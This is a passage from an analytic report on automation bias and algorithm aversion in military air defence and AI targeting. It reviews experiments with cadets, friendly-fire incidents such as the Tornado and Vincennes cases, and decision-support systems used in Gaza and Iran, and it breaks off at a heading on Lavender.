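Kahn and colleagues then looked at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against what they saw. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. The researchers concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians but just as prone to algorithm aversion, and that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups. Their comparison of cadets with civilians holds up fairly well, but their results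 probably don't support the conclusion that aversion was far more common than bias.

#### How often the cadets followed wrong advice

The 3.9% rate of following wrong advice is 20 out of 516 trials. About half of those trials had correct advice, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. Excluding them roughly doubles the rates. A regression on only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

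Even that denominator is arguably too large. A participant whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice, and so could not switch to it. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians only 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. If their first answers in the easier test rounds were about as good, the rates rise again:

| Switched to the wrong answer as a share of | Cadets | Civilians |
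|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Those with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Those with wrong advice and a correct first answer (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The cadets' rate is less than half of the civilians' in every row, so the choice of denominator doesn't change which group did better. It matters more for comparisons with other experiments. The students in the 1999 flight experiment followed 65% of wrong instructions, and the comparable figure here is 8% or 11%, not 4%.

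#### Whether the cadets really rejected correct advice

In this study, "following" advice means switching to match it. A cadet who correctly identifies an enemy aircraft and keeps that answer after the advice agrees has not switched, but counting this as a rejection would make no sense. Kahn and colleagues describe looking for advice that contradicted the first answer.

The number of trials suggests that the analysis nevertheless included trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, or 1,180 in total. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so we would expect about 524 trials with advice before any were removed. The analysis has 516, so it must include nearly all the trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

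About 258 of the 516 cases would have had correct advice, and the cadets supposedly rejected it in 229 of them, or 89%. It is much more plausible that the cadets were right the first time in most of those cases and had no reason to switch. The true rate of rejecting good advice is therefore probably far below 89%, but the published counts aren't enough to calculate it or to show that aversion is more common than bias.

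#### Why the cadets did better

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but about equally often for AI and human advisers (6.5% against 6.1%). Neither the adviser's testing status nor whether it was an AI or a human had much effect on the matched civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it.

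The well-tested adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other, although giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible in general. Both were right about half the time on a question with two possible answers, so their advice was worthless. The best strategy was to ignore it, whether out of stubbornness or good judgment. The cadets changed their answers less than the civilians regardless of who advised them, which could reflect good judgment about AI or just confidence in their own eyesight. That confidence was at least partly justified, because the cadets were better at the task. The difference between the groups remained when the regression adjusted for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

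The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended an American academy and 72% were men, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. The surveys were three years apart, and attitudes to advice from AI may well have changed as chatbots became commonplace. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on technology. On balance, the civilians agreed in 2022 that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the cadets disagreed in 2025. That difference may be due to military training, or to three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes.

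Horowitz and Kahn's original survey offers some support for the idea that knowledge helps. It found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident and those who know more are better calibrated. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians. In the combined regression, however, people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. This doesn't rule out the pattern, because a linear regression can miss a curved relationship.

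The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because that would have required the AI to give no advice about an enemy aircraft while the participant could still respond. In the only condition without advice, participants could not revise their answers. The analysis also combines cases where participants mistook friendly aircraft for enemies with cases where they mistook enemy aircraft for friends. In a real battery, the first mistake could cause a wrongful engagement and the second a missed one, so we can infer little about either outcome from the 8.3% rate of human error.

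### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, describes a much larger study, with two experiments on a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. For the experiments, researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. Israel's use of such systems in Gaza, including one called Lavender, has been controversial largely because of fears that soldiers approve their recommendations too readily.

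According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. Adding explanations of the AI's output reduced the aversion.

The sample is almost nine times as large as the one from West Point, and the replica makes the task far more realistic than a picture of an aircraft does. But reluctance to act on a recommendation is an error only if the recommendation was right. If the target was not legitimate, the reluctance prevented a wrongful engagement. The finding therefore shows how willing soldiers were to use AI advice, and we can't convert it into a rate of missed engagements without knowing which targets they should have attacked.

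The effect of collateral damage is also ambiguous. The threshold formula requires stronger evidence when more civilians may die, so a soldier who demands it is not necessarily averse to algorithms. Algorithm aversion in the strict sense would mean demanding more evidence from an AI than from an equally accurate human.

An explanation can make soldiers more willing to accept recommendations without making them any better at spotting bad ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 recommendations are right and soldiers accept 60% of both the right and the wrong ones. They miss 36 proper targets and carry out six wrongful attacks. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates to 80%, they miss only 18 proper targets but carry out eight wrongful attacks. The explanation would improve their judgment only if it made right recommendations more convincing than wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting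 that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. An armed force that wants to reduce aversion should therefore test explanations on wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

### Australian cadets with a remote gun

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024, using scenarios that had right answers. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission from 500 metres away. In each clip a stranger appeared, and the cadet could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. The rules allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent, such as when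 the stranger aimed a rifle at the cadet's colleagues rather than holding a camera or phone.

Some clips had labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Cadets were about as likely to decide correctly with right labels, wrong labels or none, and the differences were not statistically significant. Dobos and his co-authors suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, possibly because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be inaccurate.

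The labels may still have had an effect. For one set of higher-resolution clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21, which is compatible with a change in the chance of a correct decision from 50% to about 40% or 60%. A change of that size would matter a great deal to the person being targeted.

What the stranger was holding mattered much more. In the first set of clips, the cadets decided correctly far less often when the stranger had a camera than when he had a rifle. Dobos and colleagues report this as model coefficients. If theirs was an ordinary logit model, as is usual for this kind of analysis, we can convert the coefficients into approximate probabilities:

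| First set of clips | Correct with a rifle | Correct with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Higher resolution | 93% | 29% |
| Lower resolution | 82% | 14% |

The cadets should have held fire when the person had a camera, so these figures imply that they shot most of the people carrying one. In the second set, with a phone or a gun, the same conversion gives at least 87% correct in every case. Something about the first set evidently made the camera look dangerous, perhaps the way the actor held it.

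The labels made no detectable difference here, where they might have been expected to help most. Many cadets were about to shoot someone holding a camera, and accurate software could have identified the object. Under the definitions used for automation, these wrongful shots do not count as following a mistaken recommendation, since they also occurred with correct labels and with no labels. They look more like misperception and a failure to use help when it was available.

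The labels also only identified objects and never recommended shooting. In the icing experiment, wrong commands misled pilots more than wrong descriptions did. An Australian cadet might have given more attention to a box marked "hostile" than to one marked "camera", which could have made the cadet's decisions better or worse.

### Why the newer results look so different

The older experiments suggest that people make mistakes by following machines, while the newer ones suggest that soldiers and cadets often resist advice from AI. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in how the experiments were designed.

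| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Own answer first? | Other tasks at the same time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator (1999) | About 6% | No | Yes | Students followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| Tomahawk | About half | No | No | Fewer correct answers with a wrong ranking than with a right one |
| West Point | About half | Yes | No | Cadets followed 8% of wrong advice, civilians 18% |
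| Australian clips | About half | No | No | No detectable effect of labels |

The share of wrong advice may matter most. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people consistently make more automation-bias errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The students in the flight simulator had good reason to relax because their aid was nearly always right. The cadets at West Point had no such record to rely on, and the Australians had received an explicit warning. Armed forces presumably won't buy software that is wrong half the time, so their supervisors will be in a position more like the students'. The newer experiments therefore probably underestimate how often those supervisors would follow a wrong recommendation.

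The Tomahawk students had no long record of good advice either, yet the wrong ranking may have misled them. Comparing missiles by hand also took more effort than looking at a wing or a rifle, and people are likely to rely more on a machine when working out the answer themselves is laborious. An air-defence supervisor's task is closer to choosing a missile from a grid than to recognising a silhouette, because the supervisor usually sees a symbol on a screen rather than the aircraft, and has to combine the aircraft's speed, height and heading with the flight plan.

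The experiments also differed in their demands on attention. The students in the flight simulator had a joystick task to distract them from the gauges, whereas the cadets had nothing to do but look at one aircraft. Skitka's written scenarios also gave people a single task, and they too produced little sign of excessive trust. Neither the cadet experiment nor the scenarios can show what happens when a supervisor is too busy to check, which is when the attentional account predicts the most errors.

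At West Point, participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. To follow a wrong recommendation, they had to abandon that answer, which many people dislike doing. In most weapons, the software's label appears together with the track, so the supervisor has no independent first impression. A force could copy the experiment by hiding the label until the supervisor has entered a judgment. This might reduce errors of commission, but it would take time and make good advice easier to dismiss. It would not help detect aircraft that both the software and the supervisor have missed.

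The newer studies also provide very little evidence about omissions. Of the experiments in this section, only the MIT simulation counted both wrongful attacks and missed targets while people supervised weapons that could fire on their own, and it had three participants in veto mode. The claim that military personnel resist automation therefore mostly concerns whether they accept advice they have noticed.

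Finally, the imagined stakes may have made the Israeli personnel more cautious and the Australian cadets readier to fire. The Israeli personnel were judging planned strikes that might harm civilians, and they became more reluctant as the expected harm increased. The cadets were protecting colleagues from a stranger who might shoot at any moment, and they seem to have fired at many people who posed no threat. The studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove anything, but it is consistent with the idea that a missed threat matters more, relative to a mistaken shot, when the people at risk are one's own. An air-defence crew that believes a missile is approaching it is in a situation much more like the cadets'.

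## Air defence incidents and what investigators found

In March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait believed that a missile was coming straight at it. The crew fired, and shot down a British Tornado on its way home. Investigators of such cases have no control group and usually only one event to study, but the weapons were real and so was the danger. These are the main American cases:

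| Incident | What the equipment reported | What people did | Mode | Human error and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, May 1987 | An Iraqi jet, but not the missiles it launched | Held fire and left an automatic gun on standby | Approval | Omission; missed engagement |
| USS Vincennes, July 1988 | A climbing aircraft of unknown type | Took it for a descending fighter and fired | Approval | A wrong act, but not on the machine's advice; wrongful engagement |
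| RAF Tornado, March 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Launched an interceptor | Probably approval | Commission; wrongful engagement |
| Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Readied the launchers, then did not stop the interceptor | Veto | Omission, after an accidental release; wrongful engagement |
| Tower 22, January 2024 | Possibly nothing | Did not stop a drone | Unclear | Possibly an omission; missed engagement |
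| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Tracks that the crew took for missiles | Fired on returning Navy jets | Approval | A wrong act; wrongful engagement |

Patriot has both control modes under other names: "semi-automatic" is approval mode, and "automatic" is veto mode.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base shortly before three in the morning. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the interceptor hit it and killed both men aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the battery's crew saw on their radar screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading directly for them. A transponder query brought no reply. The track now met every criterion for classification as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired,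 as the rules for self-defence allowed.

The jet's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, and the inquiry thought this made the accident more likely. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The inquiry wanted much tighter criteria, based on what Iraq was known to have. But *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) points out that a system with too narrow a definition of its targets will fail to recognise a real missile that flies a little slower or at a different angle.

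Accounts differ on which mode the battery was in. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. That suggests approval mode, but the ministry's summary does not specify the mode. The ministry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal (2004) later reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take to mean that it fired by itself.

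Other sources don't settle the matter. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco write in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that in both Gulf wars Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. The software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, however, so that description may not apply. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack. Bode and Watts write that Patriot operators have "a few seconds" to use their veto. The official figure of one minute is a better guide here because it describes the time this Patriot crew had to decide, whereas "a few seconds" describes the weapon in general.

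The official wording best fits approval mode, which makes the crew's acceptance of a wrong label an error of commission. In veto mode, it would have been an error of omission.

It is much harder to call this automation bias. The students in the flight simulator neglected accurate gauges in front of them, but this crew had no comparable source to check. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on false alarms.

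The crew could have waited, and the inquiry believed that the system would then probably have relabelled the jet as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting might have killed the crew.

### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at any target before the system engaged it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives the fullest published account of what they did in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but nothing would fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This restored something like approval mode, in which the system does not fire if the operator does nothing.

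On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that was not there. Investigators later blamed the false track on electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

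Nobody had labelled the jet hostile and, as far as Hawley's account shows, neither had the software. A stricter threshold for attacking aircraft would not have saved it, because the false alarm concerned an empty patch of sky. The order to make ready had the effect of approving a launch, but the person who gave it didn't know that. The commanders' second check depended on the same switch as the launch, so the director could not prepare to fire without launching a missile.

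An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director for an omission, failing to terminate the engagement, rather than for giving the order. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the board thought the evidence available after the launch was sufficient reason to do so. Hawley considers this unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what their training and commanders had taught them. He also doubts the launch crew knew for certain that it had hit an F/A-18. His account is well informed, but he had argued against relying on automatic mode since 1992, and he only outlines the board's reasoning.

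According to Bode and Watts, the two shootdowns accounted for 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, a rate the Army called unacceptable. Aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, so two shootdowns come to about one per 20,000 sorties. Many of those sorties never went near a Patriot, so the risk to pilots who flew near one was higher.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The airliner headed towards the ship, which shot it down within about seven minutes, killing all 290 people aboard.

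Writers have drawn opposite lessons from this. P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* says the crew believed the ship's Aegis combat system despite other evidence. Aegis was also suspected at the time, until leaks from the Navy's investigation put the blame on the operators, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported. Kahn and colleagues hold that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognise this.

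The official report supports only half of that second reading. In an endorsement included in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, writes that the sensor data were accurate, which means Aegis did show the airliner climbing. But he adds that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft, which was a matter for human judgment, so the crew had no correct "civilian" label to reject.

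A crew member labelled the airliner an F-14 after picking up a transponder reply in a military mode that Iranian F-14s used. The airliner was not sending that reply. It may have come from another aircraft near the Bandar Abbas airfield, because the operator had aimed the query there and the aiming point did not follow the airliner unless someone moved it by hand. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room disputed the label.

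The mistake about altitude puzzled Crowe most. The captain received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the sailor relaying them began to say that it was descending. Three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. The captain gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, when the airliner was above 13,000 feet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the crew had also misread the data on speed and bearing.

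The investigators never satisfactorily explained the altitude reports. Bode and Watts point to a change in the airliner's track number. Aegis had automatically changed it from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 then went to an American jet landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft descending. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Expectation may also have contributed, as it seems to have done when the airline-type pilots "remembered" cues that had never been on their screens.

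The captain ordered the shot, so this was a wrongful engagement caused by a wrong act. It was not a commission error in Skitka's sense, because the false information came from the crew's reports and not from the sensors. The report describes no one who saw the correct altitude and rejected it, which rules out a simple case of algorithm aversion. The crew misread correct data, and the system's design made that mistake easy. Crowe recommended that the ship's large screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that designers separate crucial information from the rest.

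Crowe thought a correct reading probably would not have saved the airliner, because the crew had already designated it "unidentified assumed hostile", it did not answer repeated warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes. But Crowe was defending a Navy crew, and he laid the principal responsibility on Iran. The actions of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, are some evidence against his view. The Sides had no Aegis but received the same radar data through a link. Bode and Watts report that its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The Sides is the nearest thing to a control group in any of these cases, though not a very good one, because it was not in a gunfight.

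### Threats that nobody stopped

The captain of the Vincennes had a recent reason to fear waiting too long. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21. The crew had watched the jet for an hour. Bode and Watts, relying on a later study, write that the Stark's captain decided not to engage it. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, instead found that the captain was not in the combat information centre when the Mirage fired, and that the officers there did not treat the jet as a threat in time.

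The radar tracked the aircraft but gave no warning of the missiles, which a lookout spotted seconds before they hit. The Stark also carried a Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot down missiles on its own, but the crew had left it on standby. In that mode the gun would not fire by default, and the crew's failure to change the setting was an error of omission that led to a missed engagement.

The crew had some reason to be calm. Iraqi aircraft regularly attacked merchant ships in the Gulf, but Iraq was not at war with the United States. Nearly every Iraqi jet that an American ship tracked would have been harmless to it, so a crew that fired at all of them would almost always have been wrong. But warning a jet by radio, calling the captain or raising a gun's readiness would have done much less harm than firing a missile at a neutral aircraft. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the officer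 in charge of the combat information centre, and both left the service.

The drone attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, is harder to classify. On 28 January 2024, a one-way attack drone hit the living quarters, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40. Within days, American officials had given the press two explanations. One was that the defenders mistook the attacker for an American drone due back at about the same time. The other was that the attacker flew too low to be detected.

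If the defenders confused the two drones, they made an error of omission, as in the invented case of the hostile aircraft that the software labels friendly. If no sensor picked up the drone, the detection equipment failed and the people on duty may have made no error. Press reports also said that the outpost relied mainly on electronic jamming and had no weapon able to shoot a drone down. If so, even identifying the drone correctly might not have been enough to stop it. These were early statements by unnamed officials, so they are a weak basis for blaming anyone.

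### How one error changes the rules for the next

After the Stark failed to defend itself, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. According to the Department of Defense report, the new rules stressed that ships did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect themselves. Fourteen months after the Stark incident, the Vincennes wrongly shot down an airliner. The new rules had lowered the threshold for firing for every captain in the Gulf, but they can't have been the only cause, because the Sides was present during the same minutes and did not fire.

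After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18 in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything, even in self-defence, without specific authorisation from an Air Force controller. A ballistic missile often arrives before a controller can give that authorisation. Hawley says the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". Patriot units launched nothing more during the invasion, and luckily they faced no more ballistic missiles.

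So the restriction very probably raised the risk of a missed engagement, but none occurred. The lack of casualties is little evidence of whether the decision was sensible, because no more missiles came and the Air Force could have switched every battery off with the same result. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. The Army's later rule, which requires manual mode against aircraft but allows automatic mode against ballistic missiles, is less drastic because it requires human approval mainly where there is time to give it.

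Both changes moved the threshold, so each reduced one type of error but increased the other. Some of the other recommendations avoided this trade-off by improving sensitivity. After the Tornado was shot down, the head of RAF Strike Command wanted a control authority to check every aircraft's transponder after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Crowe's proposed display of whether aircraft were climbing or descending would also improve sensitivity.

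### The Army's operators and the Navy's

Patriot and Aegis can both identify tracks, recommend targets and fire unless a person intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services use them.

The Navy divides its automation into separate settings, which it calls doctrines. One queries transponders within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third clears the display of tracks that look like clutter. A crew can switch these on separately or together. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence how the system chooses and engages targets. The Navy's arrangement gives a crew more control, but the setting that removes clutter can also hide a real threat, and the crew would have no cue to look for it.

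The services also staff their systems differently. In an Aegis engagement, several qualified officers and sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Patriot's command module has two operators, and Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. According to Hawley, the Army's own board of inquiry later criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. The Army had also reduced its crews' training and experience after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. According to an account quoted by Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision about the Tornado.

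The record doesn't show that the Navy's way is safer. On the Vincennes, four people agreed on a wrong altitude, which fits the laboratory finding that a second crew member did not reduce errors. Scepticism about equipment can also lead to a wrongful attack. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that transponder equipment could fail, and advised sending aircraft to look at any contact that did not reply. If there was no time, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Under that rule, a friendly jet with a broken transponder would be treated as an enemy, as one was over Kuwait.

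The Navy had another wrongful engagement on 22 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, published about a year later, found that the ship had mistaken the returning jets for anti-ship missiles. The Navy prefers to have people decide when to fire, and here the captain decided. The investigation concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and it criticised the teamwork aboard the cruiser and within the carrier group.

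The difference between the services comes partly from the work itself. A Patriot crew may wait weeks for a missile and then have only a minute's notice of it. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the 2003 shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. Hawley's answer was discouraging, because he thinks people are very poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works.

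After 2003, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions and taught trainees how to query a track's label, but it did not lengthen the training much. Hawley reports that during tests of new Patriot software, crews still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. This evidence is useful because it came from tests rather than from further deaths, but Hawley gives no numbers.

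### A survey of 28 air defence systems

Bode and Watts looked beyond the American cases and catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 short-range systems for last-ditch defence, 11 that protect a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. For each, they recorded which tasks the makers had automated, how upgrades had changed this and, where they could, how fast the system responds and how many targets it handles at once.

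Several short-range air defence systems reportedly need about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. Russia's longer-range S-400 reportedly needs nine to ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. The paper concludes that operators have been left with small but "impossibly complex" roles, and that states have quietly come to accept this as normal. It argues that real control requires an operator to understand how the system works, know the wider situation and be able to question the machine's choice of target.

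The survey supports the claim about speed better than the claim about control. A response time measures how fast the machine can act, not how long a particular crew had to stop it. The crew in the Tornado incident had about a minute. The survey uses public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and acknowledges that outsiders can't verify the weapons' exact capabilities and don't know the rules under which crews use them. It includes some systems because they had shot down airliners, so it can't show how often supervisors fail.

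Two of their case studies involve crews working in isolation, as in the Tornado incident. In July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The missile came from a launch vehicle operating alone, without the command vehicle and large radar of a full battery. Its operators may have mistaken the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. In January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. Headquarters had warned that cruise missiles were coming. The crew tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide.

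The mode is uncertain in both cases. Bode and Watts think the Iranian crew was probably operating in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software was unlikely to confuse them. If so, the operator identified the aircraft, as on the Vincennes, and the error was a wrong action that no machine had recommended.

All three crews were cut off from the network that could have shown them what else was in the sky. This isolation matters more than whether a person had to press the button, because a supervisor who has only the weapon's own sensor data is likely to repeat its mistakes. A recent upgrade to the French Crotale system includes an infrared camera, which its maker says lets operators distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. The camera gives the supervisor a source of information that does not depend on the radar, at least for targets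 close enough to see.

### Hindsight and the cases nobody records

An investigator knows from the start that the aircraft was friendly, so the evidence for this stands out, but the crew had to find it among everything else on the screen. The American inquiries dealt with this problem differently. Crowe judged the captain of the Vincennes by "what was in his mind at the time". The Army board judged the tactical director by what the director could have learned from the evidence, and the Gettysburg investigation seems to have used a similar test. A strict investigator could have faulted the Vincennes captain for ignoring an accurate altitude reading, and a lenient one could have excused the tactical director.

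The penalties don't match what studies of omission bias would predict. The Navy punished officers on the Stark for failing to act, and the Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for the same reason. In the Vincennes case, the Secretary of Defense approved the report and said that an administrative censure should be withdrawn, according to a memorandum in the Department of Defense file. Three cases prove very little, and an obvious alternative explanation is that the people who died on the Stark and in the F/A-18 were American servicemen, while those on the airliner were mostly Iranian civilians.

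Hawley drafted a paper on the dangers of automated air defence in 1992, so its warnings did not rely on hindsight. By his own recollection, a senior specialist on the Army's inquiry told him that it had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in 2003. However, he writes that researchers in his field are good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur but very weak at predicting how many will occur and when.

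Estimating how many would require a record of the occasions when nothing went wrong, and most of those go unrecorded. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in 1991, but they led to no shootdown and the Army grew more confident. On 25 March 2003, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot attacked and destroyed the battery, as Bode and Watts recount. If he had flown on unharmed, the incident might not have been recorded outside the unit.

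Missed engagements are even harder to count. A hostile aircraft that turns back without attacking leaves no wreckage, and the defenders may never learn that they missed it. Even a missile that gets through can be recorded as intercepted. According to official figures from 1991, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the true figure below 9%. The gap arose partly because the Army counted an interception whenever a Patriot exploded within lethal range of a Scud, whether or not it destroyed the Scud. Interceptors, not operators, were responsible for most of these failures, but the high figures encouraged the trust in Patriot that contributed to the errors of 2003.

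No one has published a count of how often operators correctly vetoed an engagement, so the public record can't show how well Patriot crews supervised their systems in 2003. It would look the same whether they stopped 50 false engagements and failed to stop one, or had only one chance and missed it. Armed forces could collect the missing figures, because their systems record much of what operators see. Investigators used such recordings to establish that the airliner approaching the Vincennes had been climbing.

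## Reports on AI targeting systems in Gaza and Iran

A Patriot crew may have a minute to judge one aircraft. The software that Israel has used in Gaza and the United States has used in Iran suggests buildings or people to attack. This happens earlier in the targeting process, so in principle staff have more time to catch mistakes. It is hard to establish how well they use that time, because nearly all the public evidence comes from unnamed officials or from the armed forces themselves.

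### From a database to a strike

Israel's *Gospel* (*Habsora* in Hebrew) combines intelligence from many datasets and suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use. *Lavender* links scattered data about suspected members of armed groups. A third system, *Where's Daddy?*, reportedly alerts the military when someone Lavender has marked returns home, according to The Conversation.

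The American *Maven Smart System*, built by Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It then classifies targets and recommends weapons, as described in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

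These are all decision-support systems, so no strike happens unless people act. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describe a procedure in which an analyst examines a suggestion and the evidence behind it, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and a commander then decides whether to attack.

When several people review a target in sequence, inaction has different effects at different stages. If the commander does nothing, there is no strike. But if a lawyer or an imagery specialist whose only role is to object does nothing, the target is allowed to proceed, much as it is when a supervisor does nothing in veto mode. One wrongful strike can therefore involve an omission by one person and a commission by another.

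| What goes wrong | Human error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves a name that the software wrongly marked | Commission | Wrongful engagement |
| A reviewer has a sound objection and does not raise it | Omission | Wrongful engagement |
| Staff overlook signs that a site is civilian | Omission | Wrongful engagement |
| Staff overlook a lawful target that the software did not suggest | Omission | Missed engagement |
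| An officer rejects a correct suggestion | A wrong act against the machine's advice | Missed engagement |

The problem in the fourth row is the hardest for a commander to notice. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes software that removes options before a commander sees them. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias because a commander cannot underweight an option that never appeared.

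A participant in a training exercise recounted that software monitoring hotel cameras gave low priority to video of a man slipping out of a side exit in a simple disguise. An analyst rewound the video and recognised the man's walk, but only after another sensor suggested that he had left. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a person with a second source of information can find a target that software missed.

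### What officers said about Lavender

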